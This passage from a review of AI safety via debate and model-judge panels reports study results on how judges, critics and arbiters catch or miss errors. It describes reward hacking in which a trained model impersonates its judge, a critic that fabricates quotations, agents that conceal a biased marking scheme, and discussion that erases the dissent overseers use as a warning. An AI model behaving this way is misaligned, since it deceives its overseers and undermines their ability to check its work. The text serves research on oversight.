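The strongest early results came from debates about a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two debaters a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge read only their arguments and quotations that a program had checked against the story. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges did less well with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. Model judges were then right 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

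Those judges lacked facts that the debaters could supply. In a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others, the debaters had no extra facts, and debate offered little benefit over having the judge answer directly. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, so the debate was not strictly adversarial.

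With three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 compared with consultancy. These judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. With the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to read. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were absent in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

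Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned reward hacking, or earning approval without doing the task well. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

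When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with direct rewards for correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, whereas without the critic it fell as training went on. This stability is probably more useful than the higher peak, because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

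But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Allowing the solver a rebuttal helped in that case, but not in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

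### Where a judge can anchor

A judge may have a firm opinion before the debate starts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one.

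Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of debate, because 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and judges who guessed again would have improved. With about 100 people per condition, the nine-point gap between the final scores could also be due to chance.

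Debate helped model judges less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues then used prompts to assign the judges a right or wrong belief. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a wrong belief picked the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a wrong belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it for strong enough reasons. Like the simulated jurors, they may therefore have kept their assigned belief partly because they were playing a role.

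The evidence that human judges favour the first speaker is weaker than it looks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about four detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never varied within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. The innocent suspects may have seemed guiltier in the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second. Swapping the order within each story would separate the effect of order from differences between the stories.

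Liu and colleagues also rewrote one side's arguments to exploit anchoring, length, jargon or logical fallacies. Taken together, these changes shifted verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% CI 2.9 to 14.2). Anchoring alone shifted them by an estimated 9.2 points, but the interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers kept only debates in which the changes had swayed at least one of six model judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it, so less carefully selected manipulation would probably have a smaller effect.

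The order in which responses appear clearly affects some model judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model changed its verdict in 32% of cases when two responses swapped places, while more capable MiniMax models did so in 12 to 15%. To offset order effects, Khan and colleagues had model judges read every debate in both orders.

### What a debate safety case assumes

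A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They argue that training can make the system good at debate, and that a system good at debate will be honest most of the time. Continued training would keep it honest while in use, and the company would use it only where a few mistakes could do little harm.

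The argument assumes that the debaters do not hold back strategies that training would reward. It also assumes that they cannot win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a realistic amount of time, and that the judge does not make too many systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but systematic ones would remain.

Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in 20% of debates. If the errors are random, the true answer wins 80% of the time on every question, so honest arguments earn more reward on average. But the judge would have the same accuracy if it were always right on 80% of questions and always picked a tempting wrong answer on the other 20%. On those questions, training would reward the false answer every time. A shared anchor causes systematic errors like these, so a judge's average accuracy is weak evidence of whether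 it is safe to train against.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest requirements to meet, and don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that safety cases of this kind pay too little attention to hazards throughout a system's life, which established safety-critical industries consider from the start.

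### Whether a panel judges better than one model

A panel might dilute one judge's systematic bias, but the gains are often small. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and no discussion did better than its strongest member. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found that a majority vote of five judges did not beat the best one. A panel may still be a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

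Carro and colleagues tried panels as judges of adversarial debates. Voting worked well for human panels, whose accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Talking afterwards did not help the groups that did so, whose accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after.

Discussion made panels of models less accurate when they had to agree. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 made the right decision in 49.0% of cases after the debate, but in 44.0% after reaching a consensus. These scores are near 50% because the researchers gave half the panels a majority with the wrong belief. The drop came from the other half, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

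Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy when they discussed the debate without having to agree, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges were more likely to adopt a right answer than to give one up (27.8% against 11.1%). In the panels of copies, the reverse was true (8.6% against 16.5%). The mixed panels also had more varied personas, which may explain part of their advantage, though personas had little effect in most other experiments.

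### How discussion removes the warning

An overseer can use a split vote as a sign that a verdict needs checking. Discussion can quickly remove that sign, as it did among Shu's seven judges of computer programs. In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs that could be followed throughout, and 16 of those wrong verdicts were split. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

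Suppose a rule sends every split vote to a person who always judges correctly.

| When the rule applies | Programs the person reviews | Wrong verdicts caught | Wrong verdicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the blind round | 176 | 16 | 8 |
| After three rounds of discussion | 2 | 0 | 22 |

The rule raises accuracy from 91.8% to 97.3% when applied early and has no effect when applied late. The early version requires a person to review 176 of the 291 programs to catch 16 errors, or eleven reviews per error. Most of its success comes from the amount of reviewing, since checking 176 programs at random would catch 14 or 15 errors on average. In this set of mostly easy programs, split verdicts were only slightly more likely to be wrong than unanimous ones (about 9% compared with 7%).

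Narrow splits were more informative. In the blind round, the judges split four to three on 98 of the 600 programs. The majority was right on 65.3% of those and 85.5% of the rest. Having a person review only those 98 would catch about 34 of the 107 wrong verdicts, twice as many as reviewing a random sample of the same size. This version would take only about three reviews per error caught. It too would stop working if the judges discussed their verdicts first, because the 291 programs included ten four-to-three splits in the blind round, two after one round of discussion and none after two.

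Shu also tested an automatic check that ran each program on a fifth of its tests and cast a vote. The check's vote replaced each judge's vote, one judge at a time, for a total of 2,037 substitutions across the 291 programs. Eight substitutions changed the panel's verdict in the blind round, all for the better, but none changed it after any round of discussion.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds. Replacing one vote in seven can change the verdict only when the split is four to three, and the eight corrections involved only two programs. Discussion also corrected two wrong verdicts in this set. These may have been on the same programs, which would have left the check nothing to correct there. Letting the check overrule the panel would avoid the need for a close vote, but after discussion this corrected one verdict and made two others wrong.

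### When to overrule a majority

Another way to use dissent is to let an arbiter decide when the minority is right. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three small models from different companies answer 1,754 questions blind and then discuss them for two rounds. After discussion, they still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those. Discussion doesn't always remove disagreement as thoroughly as it did among Shu's judges. One of these agents had instructions to resist conformity, which may have helped preserve disagreement.

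GPT-4o then read each of the 686 discussions and decided whether to overrule the majority. It overruled the majority 164 times and was right in 70 of those cases (42.7%). This is better than chance, since the minority was right in only 25.5% of the splits. But if every wrong reversal replaces a right answer, more than half of the reversals must be right to raise accuracy. Under that assumption, GPT-4o lowered accuracy by 1.37 percentage points.

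The count may overstate the harm the arbiter did, because it treats the majority as right whenever the minority was wrong. On questions with several options, both can be wrong, so some of the arbiter's 94 bad reversals may only have replaced one wrong answer with another. If 24 of them did, the arbiter made as many good reversals as bad ones.

He and colleagues also trained a small statistical program to make the same decision from 22 features of the discussion, such as whether the minority kept its position and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. The program reversed only 48 majorities and was right in 39 of them, or 81.2%, for a gain of 1.71 points. But it left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted.

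The gate also needed questions with known answers, which the researchers used to choose how cautious it should be on each of the six sets of questions. They then scored it on the same questions, which probably overstates the gain. With one setting for all six sets, the gain was 1.08 points. An overseer whose questions have no known answers would have to use a setting chosen on other questions, which might not work as well.

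### Whether the check must come from outside

An arbiter that reads only the discussion may be misled by the same arguments as the agents. *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight therefore needs a signal from outside the transcript. In the paper's main test, two scripted peers gave a Gemini agent the same wrong answer to a medical exam question, and the agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases.

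The researchers compared two ways of detecting these changes. In the first, a judge read the transcript. In the second, a referee asked the agent the question again in private, without the transcript, and raised an alarm if the agent no longer gave its peers' answer.

On the exam questions, the judge did better than the referee. It caught 14 of the 15 cases where peers had changed the agent's answer and raised no false alarms, while the referee caught all 15 but raised 7 false alarms in 65 other cases. On 35 chest X-rays, the referee did better. Peers had changed the agent's answer in 19 cases, and the referee caught 15 of them with two false alarms, while the judge flagged 34 of the 35 X-rays. But the judge had never seen the X-rays, so its failure shows that a judge needs access to the evidence. If it had seen them, it might have done as well as the referee.

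The referee also had favourable conditions, because the agents' answers hardly varied when nothing else changed. Agents often change their answers when they reconsider alone, as in Hao and colleagues' experiment, and a referee could mistake many of these changes for peer influence. A more basic limitation is that questioning an agent privately can show whether its peers influenced it, but not whether its answer is wrong. An agent that started with the same wrong answer as its peers will repeat it in private, so the referee can't detect the shared error. The referee may also raise an alarm when peers have corrected an agent's mistake.

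Overseers still have good reason not to rely on what agents write about themselves. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues gave some agents a marking scheme that rewarded a wrong option. Of the 144 agents that chose this option, only two mentioned the scheme. An external check, such as running a program or looking at the X-ray again, doesn't depend on what agents write about themselves and can also catch an error that every agent shares.

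### What designers should keep

Saving the blind votes takes almost no extra work if the system has a blind round. The system should save them before asking any judge to reconsider, because most of the agreement in Shu's experiment came from judges taking a second look without peers. Rules that depend on dissent should use these votes. For example, *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept a database query only if every judge approves it. Such a rule offers much less protection once discussion has made nearly every verdict unanimous.

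Outside checks should also come before discussion, starting with the closest votes. If a person does the checking, reviewing only four-to-three splits takes far less work than reviewing every split, but it misses most of the errors. Reviewing split votes also can't find a mistake that all the judges share, so some of the checks should go to a random sample of unanimous verdicts. In Shu's set of 291 programs, a person would have had to check about 14 unanimous verdicts to find one error, which is a lot of checking for an easy task but may be reasonable for a dangerous one.

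The final report should give the blind vote and the dissenters' reasons alongside the verdict. Users would then know if a unanimous panel had been split four to three before discussion. Most dissent is mistaken, however. In Shu's set, the majority was right in 160 of the 176 split votes, so users who see only the vote counts may learn to ignore them. But they can check a specific objection, such as the bug that one of Shu's judges found and then withdrew.

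In an adversarial debate, the equivalent is to record the judge's opinion beforehand and run the debate in both orders. If the verdict depends on the order, the system should treat the question as undecided. This doubles the amount of judging, and a second person has to read the other version because a human judge can't come to the same debate fresh twice. Human judges' confidence is also worth recording. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but only 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence.
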